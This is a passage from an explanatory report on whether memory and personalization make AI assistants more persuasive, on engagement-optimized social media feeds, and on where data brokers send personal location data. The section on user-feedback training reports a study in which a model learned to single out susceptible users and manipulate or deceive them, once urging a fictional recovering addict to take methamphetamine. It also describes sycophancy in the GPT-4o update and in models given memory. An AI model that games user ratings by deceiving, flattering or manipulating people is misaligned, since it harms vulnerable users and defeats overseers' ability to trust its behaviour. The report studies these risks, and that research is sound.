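Velez and colleagues did not vary how much the chatbot knew about participants, so they did not measure the effect of personalization. Their results do count against a related assumption, that a familiar assistant can easily shift its users' opinions without their noticing. The researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, but they also told the chatbot to be restrained, and participants knew they were in a study. An operator with a detailed user model might choose better opportunities to persuade, though nobody has shown that this would help.

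### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Memory might also increase influence indirectly, because someone who feels that an assistant knows them may trust it more, tell it more and follow its advice more often. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days.

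For the control group, the chatbot kept nothing between conversations. For a second group, it received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and for a third, a summary of a long survey about the participant's personality, hobbies and recent life events. At the end, both personalized groups felt that the chatbot knew them much better than control participants felt it knew them, so they had noticed the personalization.

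People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 over the trial, while average closeness with and without memory differed by less than 0.03 points. Familiarity therefore seems to have affected closeness much more than the chatbot's memory did. Personalization also had no detectable effect on how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions people accepted, how intimate they found their conversations, how comfortable they were asking AI for advice, or how much they regretted sharing information.

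The exception was the number of personal disclosures the researchers counted in participants' messages, which rose faster over the five days with memory than without it. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a gap of about 10% that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants whose assistant had memory did not report sharing more. If the difference is real, memory helps an assistant collect slightly more personal information, and its users may not realize it.

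The null results deserve as much weight as this finding, because the researchers had planned to test closeness, reliance and regret, whereas the disclosure count was one of many exploratory outcomes. They designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects. Five days is also short compared with the years someone might keep an assistant.

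After the first conversation, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The memory group's chatbot had no past conversations to draw on yet, so the instruction to personalize its replies may have put people off. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past chats did not make an AI more appealing or affect users' social and emotional health. It did make users more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

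### Why a general argument is hard to beat

Skeptics attribute the small effects to people responding to the same message in similar ways. Targeting helps only if different arguments work best for different people, and Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute how much people's responses differ.

Suppose appeal A moves opinion by 10 points in half of an audience and by 8 in the other half, while appeal B moves the same halves by 7 and 9. Sending A to everyone moves opinion by 9 points on average. Perfect targeting would send A to the first half and B to the second, for an average of 9.5. The gain is only half a point because A already works well on everyone. If the system puts only 75% of people in the correct half, the average is 9, the same as sending A to everyone.

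By the same arithmetic, the skeptics could be wrong if a richer user model sorts people more accurately or reveals differences in what persuades them that age and party do not. According to Yazan and colleagues, the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's demographics should not help if those demographics matter little to the person. They expect tailoring to personality or moral values to work better.

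Teeny and Matz were responding to an experiment in which a language model tailored political messages to people's demographics, which did not make the messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their experiment did not settle the question. They had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and they described the result as probably "a lower bound". The two sides therefore disagree more about what a system with more information could do than about the existing results.

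Most of the experiments gave the system very little information, and few lasted longer than one conversation:

| Experiment | What the system or advertiser knew | Contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | One Facebook like | Ads over one to two weeks | Purchases, app installs |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | A ten-minute debate | Social and political opinions |
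| Hackenburg and colleagues | First opinion, reasons for it, up to nine other facts | About nine minutes | Political opinions |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | One short post per charity | Donations of up to ten cents |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies or hobbies | One conversation | Confidence in experts, a budget decision |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A long survey, or up to four earlier conversations | Five days | Closeness, reliance, disclosure |

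A personal agent like Muse, which reads email and tracks which suggestions get a response, could draw on far more information about its user than any of the systems in the table could. None of those systems could learn what works from one person's reactions over months, the way a good salesperson or an abusive partner does.

More information about a person helps only if the system can use it. When Matz and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT a fuller personality profile in early trials, it added the traits together instead of combining them into one coherent appeal, so they chose a single trait for each person. Current models are much better at working with long and varied records. But a company could also use them to write a stronger general argument, which would leave less for personalization to add.

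### Moments of weakness

Knowing when to approach someone may matter more than knowing how to phrase an argument. A lender could get a man who has quarreled with his sister to take out a loan by reaching him on the evening when he is most upset about the quarrel, without changing his beliefs. An experiment that measures opinions about tax or immigration would miss this kind of influence.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether knowing a person makes AI better at influencing them. In the study, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset while a chatbot argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size and adapted its tone, which participants did not know at first. Opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data (53%) and in 12 of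 46 without it (26%).

The result is at most suggestive, because the sample was only 24 people. Only the version of the chatbot with the data was instructed to guess the person's state and choose a suitable tone. That version also asked fewer questions, so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive rather than by interpreting their body data correctly. Changes in heart rate during a conversation about social media or the cost of living are very different from grief or panic about debt.

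Averages can also hide this kind of harm. A political campaign needs to influence many people, while a fraudster may need only one victim in 10,000. The Facebook campaigns led only about one person in 8,000 to buy something, yet the retailer made a profit. A system that had no effect on most users but strongly influenced a few who were lonely, ill or in debt would look harmless in a study that reported only the average.

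On political opinions, the skeptics have the better evidence, since the largest trial measured a gain of only 0.43 points from personalization. The evidence is much weaker on purchases, loans and other personal decisions, where researchers have not tested the detailed user models that now exist. Neither the 0.43 points nor the 1.54 times is an estimate of what those models can do.

### An experiment that would decide it

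The deciding experiment would vary how much information the system has about each person, while using the same model and giving it the same goal, the same facts to draw on and the same instruction to suit its argument to the listener. The system would have no information about people in the first group and a few demographic facts about those in the second. For the third, it would have six months of each person's messages, purchases and conversations with an assistant, all shared with consent. The fourth group would share the same kinds of records, but the system would also use them to choose when to talk to each person, while it would talk to the other groups at random times.

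The outcome should be a real decision, such as whether to move some savings to a different account, and the researchers should check a month later whether the decision lasted. The trial would need to run for months so the system could learn from each person's reactions. The researchers should report separate results for people who were under strain, as well as the average.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of people accept an offer from a system that knows nothing about them, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 12%, but only about 700 to detect a rise to 15%. If full records produced no more acceptances than a few demographic facts, the complaint about thin profiles would be much weaker. If full records produced many more, the small effects measured so far would be a poor guide to the influence of assistants with long memories. Comparing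 the third and fourth groups would show how much timing matters.

The most worrying case, in which an AI uses what it knows about people in distress to push them toward a bad loan, is the hardest to test because no ethics board should allow the experiment. Researchers could test a harmless goal instead, such as persuading people to book a dental checkup, but the results might not apply to loans, which people may resist more. Outside researchers would also need thousands of volunteers willing to share their private messages. A company that runs a personal agent already has such records and could make many of the same comparisons among its own users without publishing the results.

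## What do recommender systems show about optimizing for engagement?

Social media companies have run comparisons like these on their own users for years. They try different ranking methods on different groups and keep the ones that bring people back most often. Their recommender systems choose which posts people see rather than write persuasive messages. The goal is usually to increase engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Feeds therefore provide the longest record of what happens when software learns about people to hold their attention.

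### How a feed ranks posts

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter, now called X, has about 42 million daily users, who write roughly 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred. The platform removes illegal posts, selects candidate posts for each user, ranks them and places advertisements between them.

To rank the candidates, the software predicts how the user will react to each one. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of reaction, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The system multiplies the probability of each reaction, p, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

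score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

The weight a feed gives each kind of engagement strongly affects which posts people see. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026). Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27. A friend's vacation photo that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.1% chance of answering scores 0.10 + 0.027 = 0.127. A post insulting the user's political party, with a 1% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one, so the insult ranks above the photo even though the user is ten times as likely to like the photo.

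### When today's posts change tomorrow's tastes

A system that ranks this way treats the user's tastes as fixed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that content also changes tastes. Training a system to maximize engagement over many visits therefore rewards it for changing people's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

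Suppose a feed can show a woman either gardening videos or videos about celebrity feuds. She clicks on gardening videos an average of 0.6 times per visit. She clicks on feud videos an average of only 0.4 times on the first visit, but that visit leaves her wanting to know what happens next, so she averages 0.9 clicks on every later visit.

| Visits | Total clicks, option A | Total clicks, option B |
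|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

A system that looks only one visit ahead chooses A, while one that adds up clicks over two or more visits chooses B. Companies often have such systems give future clicks less weight than present ones, but this changes the choice only if the discount is steep. If her visits continue indefinitely, the system chooses B as long as it gives a click on the next visit more than 40% of the weight of a click today.

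The totals don't show whether she is glad of the change. Someone who discovers a love of cooking could produce the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still look successful by the usual measures, as long as the person stayed engaged.

In their notation, a list of numbers u describes the person's tastes at time t, another list x describes the item the person chooses, and engagement is the product of the two. The system tries to maximize the sum

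u₁ · x₁ + u₂ · x₂ + … + u_T · x_T

A recommender system can increase total engagement by finding items that suit a person's tastes, or by showing items that shift those tastes toward ones it can satisfy more easily. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because the platform has more content for them. Strong tastes also tend to produce more clicks than mild ones, and predictable people are easier to serve.

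Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how far this could go. In their model, an item q that a person likes pulls the person's tastes p toward it, in proportion to how much the person already likes it:

new p = p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to the same length

The step size η sets the strength of the pull. If η is 0.1 and a person starts out almost indifferent to an item, rating it 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the rating passes 0.9 after 32 showings. Under these assumptions, a system can get high ratings almost trivially by picking nearly anything the person mildly likes and showing it repeatedly, so high ratings would be poor evidence that the system had discovered what the person wanted. Dean and Morgenstern consider pleasing people without changing their tastes a more interesting problem, and they prove that a system can come close if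 its content is varied enough. Their model leaves out boredom, which would put most people off long before the 32nd showing.

### "Safe shifts"

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. A company would train a model on records of past users, simulate how tastes would develop under the new recommender, and compare the result with "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. Carroll's team tries two versions of safe shifts. In one, tastes stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the feed picked items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

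The comparison estimates how much a person would have enjoyed the items they chose if they had the "safe" tastes. A large gap between that and their enjoyment under their actual tastes is a warning sign. During training, the system gets credit for engagement under the person's actual tastes and under both safe versions.

In the example, suppose a random feed would not have changed the woman's tastes. Over ten visits the feud videos get 8.5 clicks, but with her original tastes she would have clicked on them only 4.0 times. The 4.0 counts twice, because her tastes after a random feed would be the same as her original ones, so option B scores 8.5 + 4.0 + 4.0, or 16.5. Option A, the gardening videos, scores 6.0 on all three measures, for a total of 18.0, so the system now chooses A.

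Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. A system trained to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that optimized only for the next step, but it drove most of the users toward the same narrow set of tastes. Judged by the users' original tastes, its choices scored about zero (−0.08). Adding the penalty for unsafe shifts raised that score to 6.21 but lowered engagement to 5.28, a 30% loss that the researchers call slight. The loss was 14% in a more realistic version, where the system trained on an estimated model of the users. Few companies would accept either loss without outside pressure.

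The researchers designed the simulation so that the system could gain by changing people's tastes, and they acknowledge that this incentive may not exist in every real setting. Their results show that the incentive can lead to manipulation, but not how often this happens in real feeds.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that a random feed is a poor standard for judging which changes in preferences are good. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like them would be helping him, yet a penalty for unnatural shifts could discourage it. They argue that the system has to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning what they want to like, and could ask permission before recommending something likely to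 change their tastes. They concede that a system might then try to change the meta-preferences instead. Still, asking the woman whether she wants to become interested in celebrity feuds would provide information that her clicks do not.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academic researchers working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But over three months the change had no significant effect on their polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

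The participants in this experiment had already been using algorithmic feeds, so it could not measure what happens when someone first starts using one. Its result therefore doesn't establish that feed algorithms have little political effect. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could test switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, without X's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the same one.

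| Attitude | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All three effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant but imprecise. The effect on views of Zelensky, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. The estimates come from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. That part of the experiment had three times as many participants, so it would very probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

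The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so someone who discovers an activist through the algorithm and follows him will keep seeing his posts after turning the algorithm off. The researchers found that the chronological feed would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched than for those who had not.

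The same process could explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, if users had already followed the accounts that influenced them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Meta's platforms differ from X and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than people who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

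The effect resembles option B, because what the feed showed people changed what they later chose to see. But it is not evidence that X's software gained clicks by changing people's politics, or that anyone intended it to. The direction of the effect depended on what X's algorithm promoted in 2023. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one, and posts from news organizations made up 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. Another platform, or X in another year, might shift opinion the other way or not at all.

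Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party and its supporters. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are harder to change in the short term than opinions about current events.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A more targeted change did affect hostility between the parties. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked the political posts in each person's feed for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. After three ordinary days, the extension spent seven days moving flagged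 posts down some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's.

People whose exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group with unchanged feeds. People who saw 23% more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group. Either effect could plausibly be close to zero or about twice as large. The researchers compare the effects to three or more years of the long-term rise in US polarization, which makes them sound bigger than two degrees out of 100. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading when they saw fewer hostile posts, but this difference was gone by the final survey. About three quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so probably few were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

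The changes had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a few percent, which would matter to a company. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative ranking systems in a larger experiment with 9,386 social media users, also during the 2024 campaign, and reports less polarization without reduced engagement. If this holds up more widely, platforms could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement.

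### What people click on and what they say they want

An engagement-based feed gives people more of what they react to, which may not be what they would choose on reflection. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then rated every post without knowing which feed it came from.

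The posts that Twitter's algorithm chose were angrier than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall, but they liked its choices of political posts less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. For political content at least, time spent is therefore a poor measure of what people want.

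Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted were negatively correlated with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

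Their explanation centers on replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that fit their values, but they replied to posts that fit much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. If a user argues with a post, the system, which weights replies heavily, shows more posts like it, and the user argues again. The researchers have not tested whether this loop causes the mismatch, and they had records of individual reactions from only 149 people. But the loop would explain how a system could track someone's reactions closely and still keep showing them things they object to.

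Ranking posts by what users say they want has its own problems. Milli and colleagues used users' ratings to build a third feed from the same 20 or so posts, keeping the ten each user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out posts from the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the user's own party but about as many on the opposing one. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favor of less hostile posts. A platform choosing from millions of posts, rather than 20 or so, might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

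### From likes to thumbs-ups

Developers of AI assistants can make a similar mistake if they train on users' ratings. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but not that the answer was true or good for them. Training on these ratings can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them without good reason.

The best-known experiment on this risk comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. They trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The model learned to win good ratings by manipulating or deceiving users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, it learned to recognize them from the conversation and manipulate them, while treating most other users normally. In one conversation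 it encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his work.

This result is old. The model was weak by current standards, the users were simulated, and no company is known to train an assistant on ratings alone. The result still matters because it shows what the incentive can lead to and why average behavior can be misleading. A reviewer who sampled 20 of the model's conversations at random would have about a 67% chance of seeing no susceptible user.

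A milder form of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released, then withdrew, an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

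Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this link directly in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' responses with and without this context. Models tended to agree with people more when they had it, and a profile summary of the user produced the largest increases, such as 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models. Some became more agreeable even when the context was artificial and unrelated to the user, so part of the increase may come from long inputs in general.

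Memory could have this effect when, for example, the man who quarreled with his sister over the loan asks whether she is being unreasonable. A model that has no record of the quarrel has to ask what happened. If its notes include that he finds her unreasonable about money, it may treat his version as true from the start, and his thumbs-up would reward it for doing so.

The evidence on whether this harms people over time is thin and mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which three weeks of conversations with sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. They also cite a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes it measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more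 because they were already struggling. In the five-day trial described earlier, memory did not make people rely more on an assistant's advice.

Li and colleagues suspect that assistants could influence people more strongly than feeds do, because an assistant writes its responses instead of choosing among existing posts. If a man clicks on stories about selfish relatives, a feed has to find another story like them, but an assistant can argue that his own sister is selfish and answer the objection he just raised. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and no one has compared the size of the two effects.

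### Where the comparison breaks down

Conversation also gives users more control. Someone tired of arguments on X can click "Show less", which may not work, but he can tell an assistant in plain words to stop flattering him or to help him get on better with his sister. The request about his sister is a meta-preference of the kind that Ashton and Franklin want systems to learn, and he can state it without waiting to be asked. He can also ask why the assistant recommended something. The answer may be unreliable, since a model has no dependable access to how its training shaped it, but he can question it.

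Agents give developers better measures of success than clicks. A traveler can check whether an agent booked the right flight at the agreed price, and a company that trains on such results has less reason to reward flattery. But much of what people ask assistants for, such as advice about relatives, is harder to check. An agent can also spend money or send a message by mistake, whereas a bad recommendation in a feed only takes up space until the user acts on it.

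Assistants are also harder for outsiders to study than social media feeds. Two of the experiments on X used browser extensions, and researchers could compare the ranked feed with the chronological one. An assistant has no chronological version, although researchers can compare it with memory on and off. Its conversations are private, and each user gets different answers. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen expects this to make existing problems with access worse. Bogen, who once worked on AI policy at Meta, recalls that Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers in 2021 while they were studying political advertising and misinformation on the platform.

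A company's incentive to prolong use also depends on how it earns money. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. An assistant that costs $20 a month brings in the same amount whether the subscriber sends ten messages or 1,000, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses. This weakens the reason to prolong conversations, but the company still needs the subscriber to renew. Bogen argues that language models are similar enough for users to switch easily, so companies want to use what an assistant knows about people to keep them from leaving. In the two-option example, a subscription business would count renewals instead of clicks, and would still favor option B if it made renewal more likely. The man might renew because the assistant helped him make peace with his sister, or because he now confides in it instead of her. Companies that also carry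 advertising or take a fee on purchases have a further reason to keep him talking.

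## What does the data broker trade show about where personal data ends up?

Data brokers make money by selling information about people, whereas a company that runs a feed or an assistant has some reason to keep such information to itself. Brokers have operated in the US for decades with little regulation, so their trade provides the best record of where personal data can go after it leaves the company that first collected it.

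### From a weather app to a police search

Suppose a woman in Sacramento opens a weather app in the parking lot of a cancer clinic at 9:12 on a Tuesday morning. Months ago, she let the app use her location to get a local forecast. The app creates a record that omits her name but includes her coordinates, the time and her advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognize her phone.

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways a phone's location can leave a weather app. Some brokers pay developers to build in a software development kit, ready-made code that sends the location to the broker, in some cases even when the app isn't open. Location can also leave through real-time bidding, the automated auction that decides which ad the user sees. In the milliseconds before the ad appears, the exchange sends many potential buyers a description of the ad slot, which may include the user's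 advertising ID and coordinates. Buyers can keep this description even if they lose the auction. A broker can therefore collect locations by taking part in auctions, without any agreement with the app's developer.

Aggregators then buy records from many collectors and merge them. Gravy Analytics, one of the largest, bought from suppliers that had bought from others. It sold mainly to businesses, while its subsidiary Venntel supplied government agencies. Other companies build search tools on such data. One such tool, Webloc, lets an investigator find the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Its customers include the US military, immigration authorities and the police in Elk Grove, California, according to *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

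An officer investigating a theft at the clinic could search for every phone in the parking lot that morning and then look up where each one is usually located overnight. For most people that is home, and property records often give the owner's name. The officer would then know who the woman is and that she was at a cancer clinic.

She agreed to share her location only for the forecast, so every later step is secondary use. Her phone can show her that the weather app used her location, but not who received it. She has no account with the aggregator and has probably never heard of it. The aggregator may not know which app the record came from, and each company can assume that an earlier one obtained her consent. If she withdraws the app's permission, it stops producing new records, but the buyers still have the copies already sold.

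### A prayer app and a dating app

The best-known real case involves Muslim Pro, an app that uses location to calculate prayer times and the direction of Mecca. In 2020 the news site Motherboard traced the app's data to X-Mode, a broker that sold to military contractors. It also reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data through a separate product from the company Babel Street. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, citing Motherboard, describes the command as buying access to location data from Muslim Pro, which had more than 98 million downloads, and from other consumer apps. Motherboard's story is good evidence that the military bought data from ordinary apps and that Muslim Pro's data reached its contractors, but weaker evidence that the command tracked the app's users.

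Private buyers can do similar things. In 2021 a Catholic news site, The Pillar, used commercial data from the dating app Grindr to follow one phone between gay bars, a priest's residence and his office. The data contained no name, but the places were enough to identify the priest, a senior official of the US bishops' conference, who resigned.

### What investigators found at Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica used data about the friends of people who had installed a Facebook app. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built the app in 2014 and paid people to take a personality questionnaire. He then passed data to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, which wanted to predict American voters' personalities from what they had liked on Facebook. Facebook's rules prohibited Kogan from selling or transferring the data, but Facebook could not enforce those rules on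 copies that had left its servers. It asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that this had been done. In 2019 it agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its privacy practices, including those in this case.

The UK's data protection regulator examined the company's servers, judged its methods mostly ordinary, and reported to Parliament in October 2020. Much of the company's other data came from commercial sources, and it probably exaggerated when it claimed in its marketing to hold thousands of facts about every American adult. Some of its staff doubted that its predictions were accurate.

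No investigator measured whether Cambridge Analytica changed anyone's vote. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on US campaigns and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections is about zero. The estimate does not cover gains from turning out a campaign's own supporters, and an average can hide effects on small groups. The known facts about Cambridge Analytica show that data collected for one purpose was used for another, but they provide little evidence of how well its political advertising worked.

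### Orders from the FTC, and a breach

In January 2024 the FTC banned X-Mode, by then called Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data, such as records of visits to clinics and places of worship, in the first ban of its kind. In December 2024 the FTC brought cases against Gravy Analytics, Venntel and another broker, Mobilewalla. It accused Mobilewalla of collecting data from ad auctions, including those it lost, which is how the Sacramento record could have leaked. It accused Gravy of continuing to use data after learning that people had not given informed consent.

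These cases ended in orders about future conduct rather than fines. The Gravy order allows the company to sell sensitive location data in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement, so it may protect a woman from advertisers but gives her much less protection from the police.

About a month after the FTC announced the Gravy case, hackers published a sample of data stolen from the company. It contained tens of millions of location points, including some from military bases and the White House, and listed thousands of apps. Tinder was one of them, but said it had no relationship with Gravy. This is plausible, because brokers can get an app's data through ad auctions without ever dealing with its developer. The thieves were not bound by Gravy's contracts or supervised by a regulator, and could use the records for blackmail or stalking. Collecting so much data in one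 place creates this risk even if all of a broker's customers behave well.

### What the police must ask a judge for

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant from a judge before they search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the checks they write or the numbers they dial. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

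In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone companies' records of which cell towers a phone has used. Those records had logged Timothy Carpenter's location an average of 101 times a day. The Court reasoned that such records reveal far more than bank checks do, and that people can't avoid creating them because they can hardly do without a phone.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the exception to data held by an internet company. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police had footage of a man who seemed to be talking on a phone, but no suspect. They got a warrant that required Google to produce location data for phones within 150 meters of the bank around the time of the robbery. According to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026), Google searched the accounts of more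 than 500 million users and found 19 that matched. Google eventually named three people. One, Okello Chatrie, was later convicted, and the other two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery.

The Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data were too little to count as a search and that users had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and even a short record could show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Google also repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices would not work correctly without it. The Court did not decide whether this particular warrant was valid, so the ruling doesn't ban such searches.

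### What agencies can buy without asking

Both rulings concern data that the government forces a company to hand over. Neither decides whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data, and Resch finds no court that has settled the question. Agencies think they don't need one. Personal data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy is called commercially available information.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 leaves a similar gap. It bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government. But the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* points out that it does not cover data brokers, which hardly existed at the time. A company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can sell it to a government agency.

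Several of the reasons in *Chatrie* would apply to the woman's weather app. The data can be just as precise, and she knows even less about who receives it than Google's users did. The Court also noted that people consult their Location History like a personal journal, but this reason fits less well because people don't consult the records of ad auctions. A government lawyer could also argue that a broker selling data willingly differs from a company ordered to hand it over. However, a landlord isn't allowed to sell the police a key to a tenant's apartment, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology uses a similar comparison to argue that payment should make no difference.

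On March 18, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel declined and said the FBI buys commercially available information, which "has led to some valuable intelligence for us". Many commentators took this as confirmation that the FBI buys location data. FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI later told reporters Patel had not said so. In *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, Uren (2026) reports that Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, said in 2023 that the bureau had used such data in a past pilot program and had no plans to use it again.

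At the same hearing, Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases. He argued that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He compared it to trash left on the curb, which police may search without a warrant. But people know they are putting out their trash, while the woman in Sacramento doesn't know that her phone sent anything to an auction. The FBI can also arrest her, which an advertiser can't. Cotton's stronger point is that the data can help solve crimes, as it did in Virginia. But the police there had a warrant, so the case doesn't show that they need access without one.

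The federal firearms agency, ATF, ran more than 300 warrantless searches with Webloc, according to Wyden and Representative Michael Cloud. In one suspected arson case, a prosecutor and a judge raised concerns about the data, and the agency got a court order for cell tower records instead. ATF canceled its contract in June 2026, saying the tool did not meet its needs.

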